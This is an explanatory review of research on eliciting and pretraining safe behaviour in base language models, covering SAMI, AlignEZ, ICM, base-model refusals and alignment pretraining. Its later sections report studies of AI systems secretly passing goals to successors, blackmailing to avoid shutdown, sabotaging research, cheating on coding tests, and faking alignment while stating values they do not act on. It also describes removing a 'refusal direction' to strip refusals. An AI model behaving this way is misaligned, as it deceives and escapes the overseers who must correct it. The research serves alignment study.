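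Askell's 14 invented conversations were an early example of elicitation by prompt. Two methods from 2023, URIAL and RAIN, developed the idea without changing the model's weights. URIAL, by Lin and colleagues, puts behavioural principles and a few worked answers before the user's question. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* that this prompt let a base model match Mistral 7B Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on example answers, and even Llama 2 70B Chat, which had also gone through RLHF. RAIN adds a search in which the model writes part of an answer, scores it for harm, and backs up to try another continuation if the score is poor. People write the scoring instruction, and the model must be able to recognise harm.

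Later work shows that base models don't always judge responses well when simply asked. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave the Llama 3.1 70B base model the prompt from Askell's team and asked it which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The failure was mostly due to the prompt. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues added one example comparison with a randomly chosen label, and accuracy rose to within a percentage point of what the model achieved with several correctly labelled examples. A random label can show a model what the task looks like but not which responses are better, so the model must have learned the standard it applied during pretraining.

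### Training a model to follow written principles

SAMI, a method from Fränken's team, uses written principles instead of worked answers. A language model writes several versions of each principle, including its opposite, and combinations of these versions serve as constitutions. For example, one constitution may say that answers should be harmless, and another that they should be harmful. The base model answers the same question under each constitution, and training then strengthens the association between each answer and the constitution that produced it.

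For a question $x$, constitutions $c_1, \dots, c_C$ and the answers $y_1, \dots, y_C$ written under them, training maximises the average over $j$ of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right).$$

The first term compares an answer with the other answers under the same constitution. The second compares the answer's probability under its own constitution with its average probability under all of them. Both estimate mutual information, which here means how much knowing the constitution helps predict the answer.

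Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, and a cautious answer has a probability of 0.02 under the harmless constitution and 0.01 under the harmful one. The second term is then $\log(0.02/0.015)$, or about 0.29. If training lowers the probability under the harmful constitution to 0.001, the term rises to 0.64.

SAMI's objective rewards a dangerous answer under the harmful constitution just as much as a careful answer under the harmless one. It therefore trains a model to follow whichever principles are in its prompt, so the model is only as safe as those principles.

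The main safety test used Mistral 7B and 250 questions from the harmlessness part of a public dialogue dataset. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with SAMI for three rounds to the base model's 77% of the time, and 66% of the time on helpfulness questions. Against Mistral 7B Instruct, the SAMI-trained model won 57% of the harmlessness comparisons and 54% of the helpfulness comparisons. With 250 questions, the 54% result could easily be due to chance. The test did not include a model trained with RLHF.

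GPT-4 judged which answer fitted the principles better, a criterion that can favour caution over accuracy. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model listed tools and steps. The SAMI model replied that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions and suggested a locksmith. The second answer is more cautious, but its legal claim is doubtful if the lock is your own.

Fränken and colleagues describe the method as needing no human oversight, but they had Claude Opus, a model Anthropic had already aligned, write the principles about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tried a much weaker model, Mistral 7B Instruct, but only for principles about summaries. The dependence is small in practice, since a person could write such principles in an afternoon, but the standard of harmlessness still came from outside the base model.

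### Steering with a helpful and a harmful role

In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) have the base model describe its own standard for good and bad answers. Their method, AlignEZ, prompts the model to describe a helpful agent and a harmful agent, then to answer each question once as each agent. It records the model's activations at the end of each answer and subtracts one set from the other. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a table of numbers, to find the main directions in which the two sets differ.

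When the model answers a new question, AlignEZ changes its activations $z$ along each chosen direction $\theta$:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma(\langle z,\theta\rangle)\,\theta.$$

For safety, $\alpha$ is −1 and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. For example, if $\theta = (1, 0)$, the edit changes $z = (3, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$ but does not change $z = (-3, 2)$. AlignEZ makes these edits in five layers without changing the model's weights.

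Adila and colleagues tested four base models on four kinds of task, and GPT-4 compared the answers from before and after the edit. The net win, which is the percentage of answers judged better minus the percentage judged worse, averaged 7.2% and was positive in 14 of 16 cases. The safety task used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The last two columns show ITI and CAA, steering methods that used human preference labels.

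| Base model | Better | Worse | AlignEZ, net | ITI, net | CAA, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.6 | 25.8 | −2.2 | −4.0 | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

On safety, AlignEZ's net win averages only 2.8%, compared with 8.7% on the other three tasks. If each model answered about 100 requests, roughly 68 answers improved and 56 got worse across all four models, a difference that chance could easily produce. AlignEZ's overall average is therefore weak evidence about safety. Labels didn't help much either. ITI and CAA, which use them, averaged 3.5% and −1.3% on the same requests, although CAA's mean over all 16 cases, 7.4%, was slightly higher than AlignEZ's.

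One likely reason is that small base models are poor at playing the two roles. Adila's team scored the answers with a Skywork reward model. On the safety task, the helpful role's answer scored higher than the harmful role's in 55.8% of pairs for the 1B model and 71.8% for the 8B model, where 50% would mean no difference. The 1B model also had the worst safety results, and the 8B model had the best.

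The two roles may also differ in answer quality instead of safety. If a base model describes the harmful agent as vague and misleading, the direction separates good answers from bad ones, and a clear recipe for poison would count as good. In another test with the 3B model, the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness were so similar that the researchers could hardly adjust one without changing the other. Safety requires the two directions to be different, because the harmless response to a dangerous request is often to withhold help.

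Another problem with the formula is that singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of a direction, since $\theta$ and $-\theta$ fit the data equally well. AlignEZ decides whether to remove a direction by comparing it with the activations for the question, but that step doesn't check which sign corresponds to the harmful role.

AlignEZ uses no preference labels, but people choose the roles and change them to suit the task. For creative writing, the contrasting roles were a creative agent and a "dull and boring" one.

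### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues reduce the human guidance to about a sentence. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a base model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the set of true and false labels that makes the most sense as a whole. They then train the model on those labels.

ICM scores a labelled set $D$ by how well the labels predict one another and how often they contradict:

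$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

Each term in the sum is the log-probability that the model assigns to one label, given all the other claims and labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
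2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The paper gives no numbers for this example. Suppose the base model assigns these probabilities:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | Sum of logs | $I(D)$ |
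|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 |

The first two rows are exact opposites, and both are coherent. The people running the method supply the word "harmless", and the first row scores higher only because the model learned what that word means during pretraining.

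The last row shows why ICM also needs a rule against contradictions. When every label is the same, each is easy to predict from the others. The formula counts each contradiction twice, which gives a penalty of 4. But Wen's team start with $\alpha = 50$, where the last row scores −14.3 and the first scores −21.1, so the contradictory labels would score higher. ICM therefore repairs contradictions during the search instead of relying on the penalty.

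The search starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score. It may also keep one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

### Comparison with human labels

Only one of the paper's main benchmarks, Alpaca, is about safety. In this dataset, people chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Llama 3.1 70B reached 68.0% accuracy after training on ICM's labels and 65.5% after training on human labels, a difference of about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Each training pair had one annotator, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so the result may mean that the model's own standard is closer to a consensus than a single annotator's choices are.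 Alpaca also mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the paper's example is a request for a sudoku puzzle.

In another test, Wen and colleagues took a set of correct labels and randomly changed some until the set was as inaccurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did worse than models given ICM's labels. ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, therefore seem to follow a pattern that the model already represents.

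ICM can't find a standard that the task description doesn't suggest. When the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. It could fail in the same way on a company's own rule about medical advice.

For the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant using ICM. ICM labelled 6,000 response pairs from the data used to train Anthropic's released Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. The assistant trained with it won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model.

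The revised paper reports a less one-sided result with Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model. When both reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs, the one that used human labels was more accurate on average. The two assistants tied overall. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

Fan's team never tested whether their reward made a language model's answers safer, but this experiment does. It is the best evidence so far that a reward drawn from a base model's own judgements can replace one trained on human labels without making the assistant less safe. Its main weakness is that the judge was a reward model from Claude 4 Opus. The assistant met Anthropic's automated standard, but people might judge the same answers differently.

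People still chose the standard, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and collected the prompts and response pairs. In a summary of the work, Wen and colleagues say that ICM still needs a human-written task description or constitution because ICM offers limited control over the resulting behaviour. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses methods of this kind mathematically and calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels uses no supervision.

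### How much does the search contribute?

Shrivastava and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the revised ICM paper, had trouble reproducing the method, although they had checked their settings with Wen's team. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing to stop at 75% would have required true labels.

Much simpler methods came close to the published results. In one, the base model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the more confident answer when the two answers differed. Training on these labels nearly matched training on the true labels for Alpaca and for checking mathematics. This casts doubt on the need for ICM's search, but it strengthens the case that the knowledge is already in the model, since even simple methods can elicit it.

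But the simple methods match human labels only when the set of labels is small. When the team used more than ten times as much data, training on true labels improved by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The benchmarks are also easy in other ways, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no technique that worked reliably on more realistic ones (*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

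### Eliciting moral judgements

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (January 2026) applied ICM to questions of right and wrong in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used the base versions of Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 13B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The questions came from two collections of human judgements, Norm Bank and ETHICS. Norm Bank contains short claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." ETHICS contains scenarios from several moral traditions, including one where the speaker feeds a neighbour's dog expired meat.

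On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank claims, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than labels from the chat versions of the same models, even when the chat models' prompts included many human-labelled examples. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. The same two models reached only 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Often both are pleasant, as in two versions of an afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother.

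"Accurate" here means agreeing with the annotators. For ETHICS, these were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset includes only cases on which most of them agreed. The study shows that base models can recognise widely shared judgements, which is useful for safety, but it doesn't show what they do when people disagree. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so some of the answers may be in the models' training data. OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so researchers could check this for at least one of the four models.

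The study also tested for social bias by asking whether each of 213 groups has each of 38 human rights. A model fails if it denies a right to a group such as homeless people or immigrants. Base models failed on 11.97% of the statements and chat models on 9.85%, while ICM's labels failed on 4.1%. Improvements were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

This apparent large reduction in bias may come from ICM's best-known fault, its tendency to give every claim the same label unless something prevents it. On this benchmark, that would produce a very good score without any understanding of discrimination, because the correct answer is almost always that the group has the right. The exceptions are some reversed statements, such as that a group is held in slavery. A fair control would take each model's most common answer for each right and apply it to all 213 groups. If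 that also brought failures down to about 4%, the gain would come from giving every group the same answer.

Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model on ICM's labels. It classified 71.3% to 75.4% of moral claims correctly, slightly fewer than a reward model trained on human labels, yet the language model trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. The account of that experiment doesn't identify the judge, so it is hard to know why the judge preferred the winning answers.

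Like Fan's test on Toxigen, nearly all of the study measures judgement, not conduct.

### Refusals without any safety training

The most direct test of a base model's conduct is to send it a harmful request and see how it responds. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this test for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

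The prompt contained no examples or principles, but it labelled the turns of a user and an assistant, which is still a form of guidance. An assistant would plausibly decline to help with a crime, so a refusal is a natural continuation. One commenter pointed out that the same model would probably refuse less often if the assistant were labelled a "henchman" instead.

Some of the refusals also had little to do with safety. The test counted as a refusal any answer that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and LLaMA 1 often answered that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. People write such things online for many reasons, but if that fully explained the refusals, harmless requests should have drawn them about as often.

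The researchers also looked for the source of the refusals inside the models. They averaged the activations for 32 harmful instructions and for 32 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma, and the direction from the chat version also worked in the base model. Safety training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. Somebody had to sort the instructions into harmful and harmless, but the experiment used no other labels.

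### Are these base models a clean test?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the web has accumulated many conversations in which an aligned assistant declines harmful requests. A base model trained on them can learn to refuse without being given preference labels, but it is copying behaviour that human feedback produced. Safe responses elicited from such a model therefore can't show that ordinary human writing is enough to teach them.

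Developers also add this kind of text on purpose. Commenters on the refusal post quote the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to one of the tested models. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining data, and they also added instruction data. Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how behaviour can pass unintentionally from one model to later ones through synthetic data or ordinary web text.

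The base models in the experiments with SAMI, AlignEZ and ICM all came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may include conversations with ChatGPT or Claude that people posted online. When Wen and colleagues discuss contamination, their concern is that models may have seen the benchmark questions. They note that the data for training their assistant was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining corpus, but the corpus could still have included other conversations with AI assistants.

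Models trained on text from before ChatGPT give a cleaner test, because they can't have copied its safe behaviour. The models in Askell's 2021 experiment avoided harmful behaviour, and LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. A commenter on the post tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the turns, and 100% after a short introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant but didn't mention refusing. However, Pythia often wrote nonsense, and many of its refusals were of the "I don't understand" kind.

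So models do seem to learn from ordinary human writing that an assistant should turn down some requests, though what they learn may be cruder than what newer base models have learned. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Gemma's and Qwen's often sounded like a chat model's. Removing the refusal direction from LLaMA 1 also didn't stop it from refusing. Some of these differences may be because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model.

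Running ICM on a base model whose training data predates November 2022 would help separate the two explanations. LLaMA 1 is available in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, so researchers wouldn't need to pretrain a new model. They could compare it with Llama 3.1 70B on harmlessness and on a task where assistant transcripts should matter less, such as guessing the sex of a blog's author, which Wen's team also tested. If the older model fell behind by a similar amount on both, lower ability would probably explain the gap. If it fell behind mainly on harmlessness, much of what these methods elicit probably came from earlier models' safety training.

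## What happens to a model's behaviour when its pretraining text is changed?

To find out which training text teaches a model to answer safely, researchers can change the text, train again and compare the two models. This is more direct than eliciting safe answers from a finished model, which can't show which part of the text taught them. Researchers have tried removing harmful text, adding examples of good conduct, and adding text about how AI systems behave. These experiments test whether text causes safe behaviour, but not whether ordinary text is enough, because somebody has to choose what to remove or write what to add.

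### Marking sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which they scored every sentence or line of the corpus. They trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, on 3.3 billion tokens for three tasks. To reduce insults and threats, they scored sentences with Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments. To stop models from leaking personal details, they used a program that finds names, addresses and card numbers. To make Python code tidier, they used a tool that checks each line against the language's style guide.

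The team compared standard pretraining with five objectives that use the scores. Filtering discards documents with a low average score. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scored sentences. Reward-weighted regression gives each sentence a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the score the model predicted. Conditional training, which gave the best results overall, puts a special "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and when it is used, the prompt ends with the good token.

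A model that learned this perfectly would give a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

This has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, the prior over text multiplied by a weight, but the weight is the probability of a good mark instead of the exponentiated reward. In the barking dog example, the prior gave the sensible reply a probability of 20% and the advice to use poison 80%. If the scorer marks 95% of sensible replies and 5% of poison replies as good, the probability of the sensible reply rises to 83%. But a toxicity classifier might mark 80% of the poison replies as good, because "put something in its food" contains no rude words. The probability of the sensible reply then rises only to 23%.

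The average toxicity score of the models' writing fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training, which marks the pretraining text, and the model stayed about as capable. Marking the text from the start worked better than adding the marks later. The score for personal details was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout and 0.0018 when the model had the marks for only the second half of its training. But none of the models was secure, as scores kept rising for every objective when another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would provoke bad output.

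The whole improvement comes from the scorer, Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments that people had rated. Researchers also used it to score the results. The experiment therefore shows that labels help when researchers attach them to pretraining text. The standard model, trained without those labels, produced writing that scored about 13 times as toxic as the labelled model's.

### Removing harmful text

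Developers already filter their corpora routinely. Cohere's report on its model, *Command A* (2025), describes removing web domains known for sexual content and child abuse material, then using a classifier to drop low-quality pages. Experimental results differ on how much such filtering helps. In Korbak's study, filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, but it made the models less capable on two of them.

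Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that filtering out unsafe text can make a model less safe. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used these scores to build a filter for the rest. After pretraining, every model received the same instruction training, which included safety examples, and was then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's safety training. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time on the model pretrained on the raw text and 43.8% of the time on the one pretrained only on pages that scored 0.

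Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but keeping only the safest pages also removes a lot of harmless knowledge, and a five-point gap between two training runs may be partly chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. In Korbak's toxicity test, the model mostly wrote freely, so a corpus with fewer insults produced fewer insults. In Maini's test, the model received a harmful request. A model can only decline well if it has learned what declining looks like, and removing bad text doesn't teach it that.

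### Adding examples of good conduct

Maini's team therefore wrote the better responses into the corpus in three forms. First, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote mildly or moderately unsafe pages so that they explained their subject with care. One image-gallery page showed an old postcard of a lynching with only a short caption. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong. Second, the team turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other politely refuses and explains why. Third, they turned those refusals into articles of moral education.

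The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded as the team added each kind of text.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The full system also puts a warning token at random places in unsafe pretraining passages, so that the model learns to predict the token when a passage is turning harmful. While the model writes an answer, a search procedure looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning, and keeps the most probable of the rest. With this system, 8.4% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% when the model saw the warning token only during instruction training.

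The gains also appeared before any instruction training. The standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while the safety-pretrained one completed 11%. So the new text changed the model's prior, and the improvement doesn't depend on later safety training.

But this is very different from ordinary text. Researchers wrote the scoring rules and the rewriting instructions, and the models that carried them out had already learned from human feedback what a responsible answer sounds like. The refusals are example answers, given in pretraining instead of fine-tuning. The experiment supports the idea that a base model can learn safe behaviour from documents without preference labels of its own. However, the model trained on the raw text did much worse, which suggests that the web doesn't already contain enough such documents.

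### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Many web pages and novels describe AI systems that deceive or turn on people. A base model asked to continue a conversation with an "AI assistant" has to predict what the assistant would do, and it may draw on those descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the result self-fulfilling misalignment. To test for it, they pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage of pretraining on longer and better documents.

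The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered corpus. For a second, they used a blocklist of terms to remove nearly all discussion of AI, along with stories about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of each model's tokens. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

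The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly pass on its own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The team wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks on AI safety. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

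| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that no document had covered. Adding bad examples had only a small effect on the questions the documents covered, perhaps because the web already has plenty of stories about dangerous AI, and that effect did not carry over to other questions.

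The filtered model provides the most useful evidence on ordinary human writing. Its training data contained no added examples, and the blocklist probably also removed many of the chatbot transcripts found in recent corpora. Yet it chose the aligned action 69% of the time on one set of questions and 78% on the other. People's writing about other people may well be enough to teach a model that honesty is more expected than deceit. A model trained with discussion of AI left in did only slightly better than chance. So unselected text does contain information about how an AI should act, but some of it favours misaligned actions.

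A score near 50% could also mean that the unfiltered model was confused by the questions and often guessed. The added documents might then have helped partly by making such scenarios familiar. This explanation fits the filtered model poorly, because that model had read even less about AI and still did better. A good check would add documents in which people, not AI systems, face similar choices and act well. If those worked equally well, the model would be learning general decency, and ordinary writing could supply much of it.

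The benefit persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same instruction training, which included 150,000 safety examples, and then trained them on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. However, the later training concentrated on toxic and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power, so safety training on those topics might have closed more of the gap.

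The good examples also worked when they were added late. Researchers gave one model 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth of the usual amount, in the last 1% of its base training. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen them throughout. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes adding documents about compassion for animals to Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that the text a model sees last may be more salient to it. If so, that would explain why a small, late addition is effective, but it would also mean that later training might undo the effect.

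Adding the documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points. The loss was uneven, and the model that had read the documents throughout fell from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so they can't tell how much of the loss is due to chance.

### Larger models and the laboratories' own tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples, and gave a third neither. It then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

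On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did as well as or better than the untouched model. On agentic tasks, such as coding tests that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models showed no consistent difference.

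The result for the bad examples is odd if models simply imitate the characters in their training text. Tice's team also found that, after instruction training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one pretrained on unfiltered text. OpenAI's researchers suggest that text about good or bad conduct makes the issue more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. This fits with Maini's finding that a model needs exposure to harmful subjects to handle them well.

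Anthropic reported more success two months later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In fictional situations where an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, a large enough set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

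Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its pretraining prior where its safety training has gaps. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so it offered little guidance for a model acting on its own with tools. As evidence for this explanation, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

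In Anthropic's tests the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas in OpenAI's it mostly disappeared. This may be because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code, which did nothing to maintain the documents' effect. The documents themselves may also matter, since OpenAI used stories about assorted fictional AI systems, while Anthropic described the values of the particular character the model would go on to play. Testing each set of documents with each kind of reinforcement learning would show which difference matters.

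Language models wrote the documents in both experiments, so neither laboratory tested ordinary text. Anthropic's documents followed a constitution that people had written. Kutasov and colleagues say that documents can't replace good reinforcement learning.

### Two characters that behave alike

Some critics object that such documents only change how often a model plays a well-behaved AI. A story in which an AI behaves well is consistent with a sincere character and also with one that is pretending until it has a chance to act. If the model learns by something like Bayesian inference, its odds between the two, $S$ for sincere and $F$ for faking, after reading documents $D$ are

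$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid F)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(F)}.$$

If both characters would behave identically in every document, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many documents the model is trained on.

Documents can help distinguish a sincere AI character from a pretender because they can show more than outward behaviour. A narrator can describe what the AI is thinking, and a story can follow it for years after deployment, through many opportunities to betray people. Suppose a pretender would take one such opportunity in ten. After 20 stories with no betrayal, the odds that the character is sincere have grown about eightfold. But the stories provide no evidence against a pretender that waits for a situation no author thought of, because it would behave well in all of them.

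Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a simple version of the problem on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which shares out the work by giving each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. They trained another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either motive.

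They then tested the largest model on cases where the charter and the price pointed to different crews. They also repeated the experiment with 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples changed to favour the opposite motive.

| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% |
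| Lowest price | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Lowest price | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The documents determined which of two motives the model learned, even though both motives look the same from the outside. The charter is fictional, so the model can't have known it from the web. This makes the result unusually clear evidence that text alone can determine which motive a model learns. The objection therefore doesn't hold for documents that state the motive openly.

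The effect was also very easy to reverse, and the formula may explain why. Ambiguous examples don't change the odds, so only the 164 changed examples give information about the motive. If the documents had left odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and each changed example was ten times as likely under the other motive, two examples would shift the odds to about 11 to 1 against. On this view, 190 million tokens of documents supply a starting assumption that lasts only until later training contradicts it. In a real fine-tuning set, 2% of the examples could easily reward the wrong motive.

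Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that appeared in its training documents but not in its fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning examples in this test demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to instil values by describing them, because the main appeal of documents is that they might cover situations nobody can demonstrate.

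Kutasov's results give more support to training on explanations. Training Claude on thousands of transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while transcripts in which it also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. However, these were chat transcripts, so they demonstrated good behaviour as well as giving reasons for it.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the later training method. In a separate test on a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in an artificial setting, and they expect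 leading laboratories to have better training methods.

The charter model fine-tuned with the 2% of contrary examples no longer followed the charter, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the model that still did. This is the most troubling result for the critics' harder case, because asking the two models about their values would not have shown which one acted on them.

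## When is the commonest or clearest signal in text the wrong one?

Baines's fine-tuning examples were consistent with two different motives. Ordinary text creates the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It contains regularities of tone, topic, politics and grammar as well as of decency, and a method without labels has no direct way to tell which of them people want it to learn. The argument runs like this:

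1. A label-free method picks a scoring rule for some property that researchers can check without labels, such as favouring common replies or giving consistent answers.
2. Many different rules have that property.
3. So the property can't choose among them. The choice depends on something else, such as the wording of the prompt or whatever the network represents most strongly.
4. The result is safe only if that something else happens to favour safety.

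Suppose a tiny corpus has four replies about the barking dog. One rule gives a point to harmless replies, and another gives a point to polite ones.

| Reply | Harmless | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| "Your neighbour may not know. Could you have a word?" | 1 | 1 |
| "I'd keep a diary of the noise and call the council." | 1 | 1 |
| "Poison it, you idiot." | 0 | 0 |
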